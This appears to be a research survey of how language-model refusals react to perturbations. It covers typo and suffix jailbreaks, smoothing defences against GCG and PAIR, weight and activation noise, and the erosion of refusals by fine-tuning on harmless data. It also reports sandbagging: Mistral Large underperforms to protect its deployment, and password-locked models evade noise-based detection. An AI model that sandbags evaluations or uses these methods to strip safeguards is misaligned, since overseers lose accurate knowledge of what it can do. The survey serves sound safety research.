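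The fall from 70.5% to about 20% is too large to be a judging error. The initial rise from 62.0% to 70.5% is less certain, because judging errors could explain several of the 8.5 points. This part of the study counted any single compliant answer as a success, and the researchers estimated that the judge wrongly reports a compliant answer in 12.5% of cases with random suffixes, against 2.4% with unaltered prompts. Even so, a tester who tried only 25-character suffixes would badly underestimate the risk from shorter ones.

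The last column may explain why length mattered. The trained model answered fewer of the 80 ordinary, harmless requests as the suffix grew, until the share levelled off at a little over 40%. The original Zephyr still answered 84% at 50 characters. Many of the trained model's refusals repeated a stock sentence from its training word for word. Vega and colleagues suspect that the model learned to refuse any request followed by a long unintelligible string, and a short string would not reliably trigger this behaviour. They suggest also training on harmless prompts with random suffixes, so that the suffix alone no longer predicts a refusal.

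The paper contrasts this with image classifiers, where adversarial training typically protects only against changes less extreme than those used in training. The results probably differ because image training usually covers all changes up to a size limit, while Zephyr was trained on a single length.

### Random changes combined with random answers

At temperatures above zero, repeated tries help an attacker even without typos. Llama 3 answered 44.9% of the harmful requests at least once in 25 tries at a temperature of 1, compared with 23.6% under greedy decoding. Adding a random suffix to each try lowered the 44.9% to 33.3%. Vega and colleagues found that random changes on top of random sampling tended to reduce attack success overall, although deleting characters still increased it in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Phi 3.

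The thresholds account for part of this pattern. For Llama 3 at a temperature of 1, replacing characters lowered attack success by 1.1 points when success required three compliant answers, but raised it by 13.8 points when one was enough. Unaltered prompts always needed only one. The thresholds don't explain the loss from suffixes, because one compliant answer counted as success with or without a suffix.

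### Noise as a defence

A year earlier, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, had used random characters to protect models, mainly against GCG, an automated search that adds a nonsense string to a request and adjusts it until the model complies. Changing 10% of the characters in such a string could cut its success rate to below 1%.

SmoothLLM makes N copies of an incoming prompt and randomly alters a share q of the characters in each. The model answers every copy, and a judge labels each answer as harmful or not. The system then returns one of the answers with the majority label.

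If α is the probability that a single altered copy does not produce a harmful answer, and ties count as safe, the vote comes out safe with probability

P = Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to t = N

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With α = 0.8 and ten copies, P is 99.4%. With α = 0.4 it is only 37%, and using 50 copies lowers it to 10%. Voting amplifies whatever usually happens to a single copy. If q is so small that the attack string survives in most copies, adding copies makes the defence worse. (Robey and colleagues also derive a guarantee from this formula, assuming that an attack fails once a fixed number of its characters change.)

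Without the defence, GCG succeeded on 98% of requests to the model Vicuna and 51% of requests to Llama 2. Altering 5% of the characters was enough to halve both rates. With more than six copies and randomly replaced characters, both rates fell below 1%.

If q, the share of characters altered, is too large, the request becomes unintelligible. With four or fewer copies of the prompt, altering 20% of the characters gave a higher measured attack success rate than altering less. Robey and colleagues attribute this apparent reversal to judges that counted replies such as a complaint about "unrelated words and symbols" as successful attacks. Altering characters also makes the model less useful to ordinary users. With q at 5% and 20 copies, Llama 2's score on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%, and the ability to follow instructions declined steadily as q rose.

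Newer models still have trouble with typos. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that typos and odd spacing lowered accuracy by several points even in the largest models it tested, and Claude Opus 4.5 lost about as much as open models did. Paraphrases reduced accuracy comparatively little.

Vega and colleagues explain how the same noise can help both attackers and defenders. Their attack starts from prompts that the model mostly refuses, so there are many refusals that noise could turn into answers. The smoothing defense starts from attacks that already work, so noise can only break them. The effect a study finds therefore depends partly on the prompts it starts with.

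### Repairing the prompt after disturbing it

Paraphrases harm ordinary requests less than random characters do, so using them for smoothing is an obvious improvement. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) did this with edits that preserve a prompt's meaning. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, combined the two approaches. Their system alters random characters or words in each copy of the prompt, then repairs the copy with one of seven operations, such as spell-checking, translating or paraphrasing. The model answers the repaired copies, and the system takes a vote. If the vote is to accept the request, the user gets the answer to the original prompt.

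In one harmless example, a user asks for a letter to a friend about going to vote, written all in lowercase. The model wrote an ordinary letter with capitals after the random changes to the prompt, but wrote in lowercase when it received a clear paraphrase from the repair step.

The results for Vicuna show how well three automated attacks worked. PAIR uses a second language model to write persuasive prompts, and AutoDAN-Turbo combines several strategies. The last column gives accuracy on a test of following harmless instructions.

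| Defence | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN-Turbo | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 98% | 80% | 38.1% |
| SmoothLLM | 8.6% | 52% | 52% | 19.8% |
| Semantic smoothing, learned choice of edit | 2.2% | 22% | 44% | 35.4% |
| Disrupt and rectify, random choice of repair | 3.4% | 36% | 51% | 30.5% |
| Disrupt and rectify, learned choice of repair | 0% | 20% | 38% | 36.7% |

SmoothLLM nearly halved the model's ability to follow instructions, while the new method with a learned choice of repair kept almost all of it. But most of the improvement seems to come from using a small trained network to choose the edit. Semantic smoothing with a learned choice beat the new method with a random choice in every column. When both methods used a learned choice, disrupting the prompt first added only a few points.

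Lin and colleagues also found that a perturbation's strength depends on the type of change as well as the share of text altered (q). With q at 10% and ten copies, changing characters reduced GCG's success from 95% to between 3% and 10%, while changing words reduced it to between 17% and 26%. Changing words worked better against PAIR, reducing its success from 98% to between 50% and 60%, compared with 72% to 78% for changing characters. PAIR's prompts are readable sentences, which a few typos barely affect. In their tests, attack success fell as q rose, and q mattered more than the number of copies.

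Ten copies took 7.7 seconds of computing time per prompt, compared with 0.7 seconds for one. Two copies took 1.6 seconds and blocked GCG on Llama 2 almost as well as ten.

### Does the wording itself change refusals?

A model's decision to refuse can change even when the prompt stays the same, so a study of rewording needs a baseline. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four models with 7 to 12 billion weights, 20 times each, at four temperatures. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts received more than one label (refusal, partial answer or full answer). Even at a temperature of zero, 5% to 12% did, which Larsen attributes to tiny differences in hardware arithmetic and to inconsistent judging. Compliance was lowest (3.0%) at the highest temperature, possibly because the text became less coherent.

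*Prompt Injection Evaluations* tested 25 rewordings of each of about 65 requests. The rewordings got at least a partial answer in 5.3% of tries on GPT-4.1 and 4.4% on GPT-4o. Of the requests, 32% got such an answer at least once on GPT-4.1 and 28% did on GPT-4o. If every request had been equally vulnerable and every try independent, the average rates would predict about 74% and 67%, so the successes were concentrated in certain requests. On GPT-4.1, requests for ransomware text got at least a partial answer in 24% of tries, and requests for malware code never did.

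The study included only requests that the models had refused at first, so rewording could lower refusals but not raise them. Some rewordings also asked for a general description instead of what the original request asked for, and a model might reasonably provide that description.

*Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) also began with refused prompts, here harmless ones, but included a control. Replacing one word with a synonym that has no association with harm lowered refusals by 3 to 28 points across eight models. In the control, replacing an unimportant word changed refusals by at most 2 points. Ordinary variation between answers can't explain the larger drops, so some over-refusal depends on single words.

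In *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests and What to Do* (Meguimtsop and Acuna, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 rewrote requests for help with research misconduct, changing one feature at a time, and 116 rewrites passed the researchers' checks. The eight models tested refused about half of the original requests, so the rewrites could raise or lower the refusal rate.

| Change to the request | Rewrites | Refusals before | Refusals after |
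|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the act is acceptable instead of asking for it | 32 | 52% | 88% |
| States the facts that the text would hide | 32 | 49% | 65% |
| States the user's personal motive | 39 | 55% | 63% |
| Gives better writing as the aim instead of misleading readers | 13 | 44% | 41% |

Only the three increases are statistically significant. The decrease has a 95% confidence interval of −9.6 to +5.8 points. The largest effect also comes from comparing two different tasks. A model can answer no when asked whether misconduct is acceptable, and a judge checking for help with misconduct would probably count that answer as a refusal.

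A superficially similar edit had the opposite effect in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026). Jordan turned 265 refused requests for usable material into requests for an explanation of the same topic, and the models consistently answered 263 of them. The edits in both studies changed what the user was asking for, so the results are weak evidence about sensitivity to wording alone.

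Rewording has no natural scale of strength, so reversals are hard to demonstrate. The benchmark that Meguimtsop and Acuna used comes closest to providing one, with four versions of each request ordered from most overt to most covert. The models refused 85% of the most overt versions and 33% of the most covert. When asked separately whether the requests involved misconduct, they answered yes for 98%, 98%, 83% and 91%, from most overt to most covert. Recognition fell and then partly recovered, but the models still helped with most of the covert requests they had recognised as misconduct.

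*LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) tested small models on criminal-law material and found that a claim of legal authority at the start of the prompt raised refusals, although one might expect it to lower them. Paraphrasing a lawyer's introduction raised Apertus's refusals from 34 to 57 out of 200, and paraphrasing a supreme court's introduction lowered Gemma's from 43 to 34. In every case tested, refusals stayed far above the level without an introduction.

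Jordan kept the final request identical and varied only the conversation before it. The main test used 60 requests for a critical opinion about a class of institutions. After declining a more extreme version of the request, Claude Opus 5 complied 65.8% of the time, up from 29.3% when asked directly. Gemini 3.1 Pro's compliance fell from 24.7% to 1.7%. Opening with a harmless factual question lowered compliance in all nine models tested, by 3.7 to 34.5 points. On requests from public benchmarks that Opus 5 sometimes refused, declining a more extreme version first lowered its compliance by 13.3 points.

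Sensitivity to small changes also varies between generations of models. In *DUAL-Bench*, most small changes to images or text raised refusals by 5 to 12 points. GPT-4.1's refusal rate moved by more than 25 points across the changes, while the GPT-5 and Gemini families moved by less than 5 on average. Translating the request into another language affected refusals more than altering the image did.

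## What happens when noise is added inside the model?

Small amounts of random noise in a model's weights usually leave its refusals intact, while larger amounts destroy them. Noise in a model's internal activity has also increased harmful answers. On tests of ability, however, noise sometimes raises the score of a model that is deliberately doing badly. Researchers have tried to detect such models by looking for this improvement. The method worked well in the first experiments but poorly on models trained to escape detection.

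### Noise in the weights and noise in the activations

Gaussian noise consists of random numbers drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. Its standard deviation, σ, gives their typical size. About 68% of the numbers lie within σ of zero and 95% within 2σ. With σ = 0.001, a weight of 0.020 will usually end up between 0.018 and 0.022. To add weight noise, an experimenter draws a separate number for each weight, adds it to that weight and runs the altered model as usual. The altered weights stay the same for every question until someone draws new noise.

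Activation noise leaves the weights alone. The experimenter adds random numbers to the activations, the values that each layer computes while the model runs, typically with a fresh draw for every token. (A steering vector also changes activations, but in a chosen direction.)

Within a single layer the two are closely related. A layer multiplies its input x by its weights W, so noise E in the weights gives

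(W + E)x = Wx + Ex

The extra term Ex is noise in the layer's output. If every entry of E has standard deviation σ, every entry of Ex has standard deviation σ‖x‖, where ‖x‖ is the Euclidean length of the input. An input of 4,096 numbers, each about 1 in size, has length 64, so weight noise of 0.001 becomes output noise of 0.064. Weight noise that looks negligible can matter because thousands of tiny errors contribute to each output.

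Researchers also measure weight noise on different scales. Some report σ itself, while Peng and colleagues scaled the noise to each layer, so that a strength of α means σ = α × w, where w is the typical (root-mean-square) size of a weight in that layer. If w is 0.02, a strength of 0.1 corresponds to σ = 0.002. Thresholds from different studies can't be compared unless the sizes of the weights are known.

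### The safety basin

Peng and colleagues call the flat part of their safety curve, before its sudden collapse, the "safety basin". They report that the models still wrote fluently where attack success was high, which suggests that the collapse was a loss of safety rather than of language. Their phrase-matching judge could not have shown this, because it would have counted gibberish as a harmful answer.

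The VISAGE score summarises each basin by averaging the refusal rate over noisy copies of a model with α between −0.5 and 0.5, leaving out copies that refuse nothing. Models that look similarly safe without noise can have different VISAGE scores. Llama 2 complied with only 0.2% of 520 harmful requests and Vicuna 1.5 with only 2.5%, but Llama 2 scored 85 on VISAGE and Vicuna scored in the seventies.

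The basin also depends on the system prompt, the hidden instructions that come before a conversation. An early version of Mistral 7B scored 74 with its default system prompt and 21 with none. A developer who measures the basin with the prompt therefore learns little about the basin when users download the weights and leave the prompt out.

Without its system prompt, a Vicuna model refused more harmful requests after slight noise was added to its weights. Peng and colleagues suggest that Vicuna's training rarely included conversations without a system prompt, so its safety was never well tuned for that setting and some nearby sets of weights happened to be safer. The gain was modest and measured by a keyword score, and restoring the prompt could improve safety more reliably.

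### How wide are the basins?

*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment on newer models and measured mathematics, coding and general knowledge as well as safety. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the safety score stayed perfect up to σ = 0.001, and the mathematics and general knowledge scores did not change up to σ = 0.0015. The coding score fell from 0.88 without noise to 0.80 at σ = 0.003, 0.45 at σ = 0.005 and zero at σ = 0.006.

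Larger models had wider basins. The 32-billion-weight Qwen's basin was nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion version's, while the smallest version, with half a billion weights, declined smoothly and had almost no basin. In Llama and Qwen, the safety basin was about as wide as the one for general knowledge. In Mistral it was much narrower, so at some noise levels a Mistral model would still pass a knowledge test after it had stopped refusing harmful requests.

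The exact position of the edge is less certain than these comparisons. Chen and colleagues' table shows Qwen's safety staying constant up to a noise scale of 0.001, but they also report a statistical test in which more than 90% of random directions left safety unchanged at 0.01. In the table, coding had already failed completely at noise scales well below 0.01.

Chen and colleagues found flat basins for ability as well, whereas Peng and colleagues had reported a gradual decline. Chen and colleagues attributed the difference to scoring. The earlier ability tests used the probability that a model assigned to the right answer, while theirs used the answer the model gave. Suppose noise lowers the probability of the right answer from 90% to 60%. The first score falls by a third, but the second does not change because the model still gives the right answer. Both studies measured refusals from the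 generated text. Much of the apparent contrast between brittle safety and gradually declining ability may therefore come from comparing two kinds of score.

Random noise is a mild test, because almost every random direction is harmless over a short distance. When Chen and colleagues instead searched for the most damaging direction, keeping the total size of the change the same, every ability collapsed at the smallest strength they tried. They derive a mathematical guarantee from the width of the basin, but it covers only very small changes.

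Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AsFT*, tested how safe Llama 2 stayed as its weights moved in two directions. It stayed safe over a wide range along what they call the alignment direction, which runs from a base model without safety training to its safety-trained version. Safety fell quickly in the direction that training on harmful examples moves the weights. A basin that looks wide under random noise can therefore be narrow in the direction an attacker would take.

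Yang and colleagues go further and argue that changes at right angles to the alignment direction are the dangerous ones. Their own measurements make this hard to accept as a general rule. Cosine similarity to the alignment direction, where zero means a right angle, averaged 0.0006 for harmful training and 0.0085 for random directions. Random directions are therefore also almost at right angles to it, yet Peng and colleagues found a broad safe region in those directions. Something other than the angle must distinguish harmful training from random changes.

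The basin can also change when a model is fine-tuned after release. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* that fine-tuning on 3,000 randomly chosen harmless examples lowered the VISAGE score of Qwen 2.5 7B from 78.5 to 57.0 and that of Llama 3.1 8B from 67.7 to 52.8. A measurement made on the original model would overstate how much further change the fine-tuned model can tolerate.

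### Does activation noise tell a different story?

In *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, Shahani and colleagues (2025) added Gaussian noise to activations instead of weights. Harmful outputs rose by up to 27%, while chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out its intermediate steps, stayed largely intact. This seems to contradict the safety basin, since noise hurt refusals before it hurt reasoning.

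Both results can be true. The basin claim is about noise below a threshold, and 27% is the largest increase that Shahani and colleagues found, so their noise may have exceeded the threshold for some requests. Different requests probably have different thresholds. If noise of a given size flips only borderline requests, the average rises moderately instead of jumping to 100%.

How the noise is added could also matter. Weight noise produces one altered model, which either still refuses a request or doesn't. Noise that changes with every token gives a refusal many separate chances to fail during a long answer, much as 25 differently misspelled prompts give a user 25 chances. This mechanism is a guess, and testing it would require adding both kinds of noise to one model, matching their size in each layer's output with the formula σ‖x‖, and scoring the answers with the same judge.

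Perturbations other than activation noise can also make a model lose its refusals before its reasoning. Chen and colleagues saw this order in Mistral under weight noise, and some compressed models kept their text quality while refusing less often.

### Noise that breaks jailbreaks

The direction of the effect also depends on the requests. Peng and colleagues gave Llama 2 six published jailbreak prompts, four of which worked on the unaltered model. Adding slight noise to the weights made the model markedly safer against these prompts. The size of the gain means little, because one changed answer out of six moves the success rate by 17 percentage points, but Vicuna showed the same pattern.

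Attackers tune their prompts to one exact set of weights, so a small change to the weights can stop an attack from working, as can random characters in the prompt. Peng and colleagues mention altering the weights before each answer as a simple defence, but add that attackers could respond by tuning their prompts against several noisy copies of the model at once. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (Ryo, Rashid and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence based on a similar idea, which adds random noise to the embedding vectors, the lists of numbers that represent the words of the prompt, and combines the results as it generates each token.

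### Using noise to look for hidden ability

Developers and governments test whether a model has dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a weapon, and use the results to choose safeguards. Sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on such a test, would make a dangerous model look harmless. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer et al., 2024) proposed detecting sandbagging by adding noise to the model's weights.

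The procedure starts with an ordinary run of the test, which gives a baseline score b. The tester then adds noise with σ = 0.0001 and runs the test again, and continues in steps of 0.0001 up to 0.01, beyond which the models became incoherent. That makes 100 noisy versions. The whole sweep is repeated with five random seeds, each of which produces different noise. If m is the best score in a sweep, the improvement ratio is

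φ = m / b

and the tester keeps the largest of the five ratios.

Noise should almost never raise an honest model's score much, because the model has no hidden ability to release. A sandbagging model has both the ability and something that holds it back. If noise disrupts what holds the ability back before it ruins the ability itself, the score rises.

An invented example shows how this produces a reversal. A model can answer 80% of a set of four-option questions but scores 20% when it underperforms. Let A be the score it would get if it tried, and u the share of questions on which it still underperforms. Its expected score is

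(1 − u) × A + u × 20%

| Noise | Score if it tries (A) | Still underperforming (u) | Honest model's score | Sandbagging model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 100% | 80% | 20% |
| Light | 78% | 90% | 78% | 25.8% |
| Moderate | 70% | 40% | 70% | 50% |
| Strong | 25% | 0% | 25% | 25% |

The honest model's score only falls. The sandbagging model's score rises from 20% to 50%, then falls to 25%, so its improvement ratio is 50/20 = 2.5. Noise damages both models equally, and the difference comes entirely from u. If the ability had been more fragile than the habit of underperforming, A would have fallen first and the test would not have detected the sandbagging.

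### What the first experiments found

Tice and colleagues made models underperform in three ways. They instructed most of the models to answer incorrectly. Others were "password-locked", meaning they were fine-tuned to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. In the third setting, Mistral Large was told to do its best on school mathematics but came across a developer's note saying it would not be deployed if it did too well.

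The table gives a selection of their improvement ratios.

| Model | Reason for underperforming | Test | Ratio, normal | Ratio, underperforming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Instruction | Hazardous knowledge | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Llama 3 8B | Instruction | School mathematics | 1.14 | 1.80 |
| Mistral 7B | Instruction | Hazardous knowledge | 1.05 | 2.48 |
| Phi-3 medium | Instruction | School science | 1.03 | 10.29 |
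| DeepSeek Math 7B | Password lock | School mathematics | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Mistral Large | Developer's note | School mathematics | 1.08 | 1.52 |

When models were instructed to underperform, the ratio was significantly higher than normal in all 17 combinations of model and test that had repeated measurements. Trying more seeds, up to 100, kept raising the scores of underperforming models towards their normal level.

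Mistral Large is the most interesting case because nobody told it to do badly. It answered 66.6% of 30 problems correctly, while two versions with added noise answered all of them correctly. The original model wrote in its reasoning that a correct answer might jeopardise its deployment. The two noisy versions did not mention the developer's note.

Tice and colleagues then trained a classifier to separate sandbagging from normal behaviour using only the improvement ratio. The classifier, a small set of decision trees, in effect learns cutoffs for that ratio. It was right 96.2% of the time on models left out of its training, compared with 86.7% for a simpler linear classifier. It had the most trouble with Phi-3 small. The researchers concluded that the rise in performance could serve as a signal of sandbagging by itself, without an honest version of the model for comparison.

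### Three other ways to get a high ratio

The ratio has weaknesses that the averages partly hide. One weakness is that m is the best of 100 scores in each sweep, and the tester keeps the best of five sweeps, so a few of the 500 noisy versions of an honest model will answer more questions correctly by luck. That may be why normal models also had ratios of up to 1.14, close to the 1.18 of Llama 3 when it underperformed on hazardous knowledge.

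A low baseline also inflates the ratio. A 10-point gain gives a ratio of 2 for a model that starts at 10%, but only 1.14 for one that starts at 70%. Someone comparing a weak model with a strong one might mistake the weak one's ordinary fluctuations for hidden ability.

Guessing is the most serious problem on multiple-choice tests. A score can't exceed 100%, so Phi-3 medium's ratio of 10.29 means its baseline was below 10%. Random guessing on four-option questions scores 25%, so noise that turned the model into a random guesser would have produced a ratio above 2.5 without revealing any knowledge of science. In the invented example, strong noise raises the sandbagging model's score from 20% to 25% after destroying everything it knew.

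The mathematics results do not have this weakness, because a model is very unlikely to guess the written answer to a multi-step problem. They are the best evidence that noise can bring out real ability, although the Mistral Large result is based on only 30 problems.

*Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, 2026) gives a clearer idea of what noise might be disrupting. Cacioli asked three small models to underperform on 2,000 questions with ten options each. Only Llama 3 8B clearly complied, and its accuracy fell from 38.0% to 21.7%. It seemed to favour certain positions rather than find the right answer and avoid it. It chose option E about half the time, and F or G for most of the rest. When Cacioli rotated the options so that each letter had different answers, the distribution of letters barely changed. The model was right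 72.1% of the time when the correct answer was at E and 4.3% when it was at A.

Cacioli did not add noise, and he used a harder test than Tice and colleagues did. But if Llama 3 underperformed in the same way in their experiments, the noise only had to weaken its preference for certain letters. That would be much easier than disrupting a plan to deceive the tester, and success would be little evidence that noise works on a model that works out the right answer and then withholds it. Counting how often a model picks each letter could also be a simpler check for crude sandbagging, and it requires no access to the weights.

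### A harder test

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested detection methods against models built to defeat them. In their main game, a red team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and a blue team had to identify those two. The blue team classified one of the five models correctly without training them, and two of the five once it could train them.

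The blue team did not use noise. The researchers tried it after the game, when they already knew which models were sandbagging, so the conditions favoured the method. Both sandbaggers, Cedar and Oak, were password-locked versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Cedar underperformed on many tasks and had learned to imitate the answer probabilities of a weaker model. Oak underperformed only on a set of hacking challenges. Each performed normally when given the password, which allowed a fair comparison with the same weights.

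The average improvement ratio was 1.094 (spread 0.116) on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 1.038 (spread 0.076) where it was performing normally. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.018) but far too small to judge a single case. For example, Cedar's ratio reached 1.25 on two reasoning tests, but noise often raised its scores almost as much after it had received the password. The same researchers had seen ratios of about 2 in models that had only been told to underperform.

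By a rough calculation, a tester using a cutoff of 1.10 would catch about 48% of sandbagging cases and wrongly flag about 21% of normal ones, assuming the ratios follow bell curves with those averages and spreads. If 10 cases in 100 involve sandbagging, the tester would flag about 5 of those 10 and 19 of the other 90, so only about one flag in five would be correct.

Part of the weakness comes from how the ratio is calculated. Even if noise removes all the underperformance and does no damage, φ cannot go much above the model's true score divided by its baseline. The red team's rules required a sandbagger to hide at least 10 percentage points on some task. A model that scores 70% when it could score 80% can reach a ratio of only about 80/70, or 1.14, which is the same as the highest normal ratio that Tice and colleagues measured. The test can therefore barely detect modest sandbagging. It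 can easily detect a model that hides most of its ability, but such a model might have aroused suspicion anyway.

The password lock alone does not explain the failure, because the two password-locked models in the earlier experiments had ratios of 3.1 and 5.0. Those models were smaller and had not been trained to evade an auditor. Taylor and colleagues found more generally that sandbagging was harder to detect when a model was trained to imitate a real weaker model than when it was trained on outputs produced under an instruction to underperform.

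### Does a rise reveal intent?

A large, repeatable rise in score under noise, on a test that a model cannot pass by guessing, is good evidence that the ordinary run understated the model's ability, but it does not show why. A confusing prompt, an unfamiliar answer format or a needless refusal can also keep a model below its best, and noise may counteract any of them. Evaluators call this under-elicitation, and it involves no strategy by anyone. The password-unlocked models also improved under noise, so Taylor and colleagues concluded that the method does not distinguish sandbagging from innocent under-elicitation.

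This weakens the claim that the rise is enough on its own to signal sandbagging. In the Mistral Large experiment, the noise showed that the model could solve the problems, but the evidence of strategy came from its written reasoning and from the control condition, in which a note penalised poor performance instead. A flat curve doesn't prove honesty either, since Oak and Cedar often gained little from noise on tasks where they were hiding ability.

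For a safety decision, the size of a hidden ability may matter more than the reason for hiding it. Taylor and colleagues recovered the full performance of every sandbagging model by fine-tuning it on one correct demonstration from the same test. Fine-tuning sometimes improved honest models too, so it was an imperfect detector of sandbagging, but both results are useful to a tester who wants to know what a model can do. Tice and colleagues recommend adding noise when no such demonstration is available. This takes a lot of compute on long tasks, because each noise level and each seed requires another complete run.

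## Does fine-tuning on harmless data always erode refusals?

Fine-tuning on harmless data often makes a model refuse fewer harmful requests, but not always. A hundred examples can be enough to cause the drop, yet in several experiments from 2025 and 2026 refusals barely changed, and in a few they rose. Training meant to strengthen refusals may also make the model refuse harmless requests.

### The common finding and its proposed causes

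In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 100 harmless examples. The models had answered almost no harmful requests before this training, but afterwards attack success rose to as much as 85.7%. Accuracy on a set of science questions fell by only about 10%.

One explanation concerns the first words of an answer. A model writes one word at a time, and an answer that opens with "Sure" usually continues very differently from one that opens with "I can't". Harmless examples rarely open with a refusal, so training on them may make helpful openings more likely for every request. Guo and colleagues measured this at the first word of the answer, after each layer of the model, as

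m = (highest score of any refusal word) − (highest score of any compliance word)

In the safety-trained model, refusal words scored higher than compliance words near the output. After harmless training, the score for refusal words still rose from layer to layer but never exceeded the score for compliance words. Supplying a fixed refusal-style opening cut attack success by 50% without changing any weights, and training on a few safety examples also restored refusals.

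Guo and colleagues conclude that the model still recognises harmful requests and has lost only the link between recognising them and refusing them. The model's internal scores support this. Forcing the response to start with a refusal gives weaker evidence, because the model may simply be finishing the sentence it was given.

Another explanation is drift in the internal features behind refusal. In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026) found a small set of directions in a model's internal activity that accompany refusals, and tracked how closely its activity on harmful prompts matched them. Over six checkpoints (saved copies of the model during training), this match, measured by cosine similarity, fell steadily from 0.91 to 0.63, while attack success rose steadily from 7% to 41%. They do not state which data produced this curve, and their main experiments use ten harmful examples,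 so the curve may not describe harmless training.

They also added a penalty for changes along the refusal directions. Raising the penalty from zero to its highest setting lowered final attack success from 41% to 7%. This is better evidence that drift matters than the correlation is. Raising the penalty also reduced performance on ordinary tasks by about 3 percentage points.

The format of the data may matter too. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study by He and colleagues in which harmless examples written as lists, bullet points or mathematics reduced safety the most. However, Guo and colleagues found that randomly chosen examples did about as much damage as examples selected because they moved the model's weights in a direction that reduces safety, so a few unusual examples can't be the whole explanation.

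### Identical training, different results

Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on Dolly and Alpaca, two general question-and-answer datasets with 14,624 examples each and no safety-related questions. They trained each model on each dataset five times, changing only the random seed, which affects details such as the order of the examples. Each run lasted five epochs, or passes through the data, with a checkpoint after each epoch. They then gave each checkpoint 440 harmful requests at temperatures of 0 and 0.7, and a language model trained for the purpose judged whether the answers fulfilled the requests.

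All four combinations fulfilled more harmful requests after fine-tuning. With further epochs, the share of harmful requests they fulfilled either kept rising or stayed level. Two studies from 2024 had disagreed about the effect of further epochs. In one, harmfulness fell slightly between one and five epochs, and in the other it generally rose.

The five runs sometimes differed a lot. After four epochs on Dolly, one Llama model fulfilled 73% of the harmful requests and another fulfilled 82%, a difference of about 40 requests between models that a developer would consider the same. Some of this gap is probably random variation in the answers, because repeated tests of a single model also gave different results. The higher temperature raised Llama's average, but the ranges overlapped so much that a team with only one model might have concluded the opposite. Temperature had no clear effect on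 Mistral.

The reversal appeared when the researchers kept the questions but replaced the answers with ones Llama had written. Training on these did much less damage than training on the original answers. With the Dolly questions, the model was safer than the original model after one epoch but ended up slightly less safe after more training. The Alpaca questions produced no reversal. The paper shows the improvement only in a graph. It could be partly due to chance, since identically trained models in the same study differed by up to 9 points.

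Fraser and colleagues infer that the models become less safe because of new content in the answers, not because of the mechanics of training. However, the paper describes both models as instruction-tuned, while its download links lead to the versions without instruction training. If the team used those versions, the models had little safety training to lose, and fine-tuning may instead have raised harmfulness mainly by teaching them to answer questions of any kind. Training Llama on its own answers would have taught it much less of this.

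GPT-4o-mini showed the opposite result. After fine-tuning through OpenAI's service, it fulfilled fewer harmful requests than before, although some of its answers to requests for hate speech were more toxic than any from the original model. OpenAI checks fine-tuned models against its usage policies before releasing them and may add other safeguards, so the improvement can't be attributed to the harmless data. The service kept checkpoints only for the third, fourth and fifth epochs, so the model's behavior earlier in fine-tuning is unknown.

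### Harmless examples that the model refuses at first

Training on harmful examples teaches a model to answer requests it used to refuse. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, argue that a harmless example can teach the same thing if the model would initially have refused it. They tested this by inserting alarming keywords into ordinary instructions and keeping the original harmless answers. The table gives some of their results for Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers measured attack success by phrase-matching on 520 harmful requests.

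| Position of the keywords | Keywords | Training prompts refused beforehand | Attack success after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 100% | 17% |
| End | 4 | 94% | 5% |
| Scattered | 1 | 33% | 11% |
| Scattered | 2 | 43% | 32% |
| Scattered | 4 | 91% | 69% |

The same four keywords did far more damage when scattered than when placed together at the end, although the model refused about as many prompts beforehand in both cases. Wang and colleagues think that when the keywords are always at the end, the model can learn to ignore whatever comes last without changing its other refusals. When the keywords are scattered, no such rule works, so the model learns to refuse less in general. On this account, harmless data misaligns a model only when the model initially refuses much of the data and no simple cue explains when to answer. Each result in the table comes from one training run, which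 is enough to support a difference between 5% and 69% but not one between 5% and 11%.

The smaller Llama 3.2 3B showed a reversal during training. With keywords at the end of the prompt, harmful compliance rose early and then fell most of the way back by step 300. With scattered keywords, it fell back only partly. Someone who tested the end-of-prompt version early in training would have found a serious problem that had mostly disappeared by the end.

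For a stronger effect, the researchers rewrote whole instructions to make the model more likely to refuse them. In one case, a question about the difference between a virus and a worm became one about "these two malicious computer programs". Training on 1,000 rewritten instructions with their original answers raised the attack success rate on Llama 3.1 8B from 1% to 94%. The model still refused only 3.5% of ordinary harmless requests.

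The 94% figure also comes from phrase-matching, and it overstates the harm. A judge gave the answers an average score of 2.82 on a scale from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful help), compared with 4.64 after training on openly harmful data. Even some of the top scores seem too high. For example, one went to a "fake news story" that was meant to cause panic but was mostly a conventional report on climate change.

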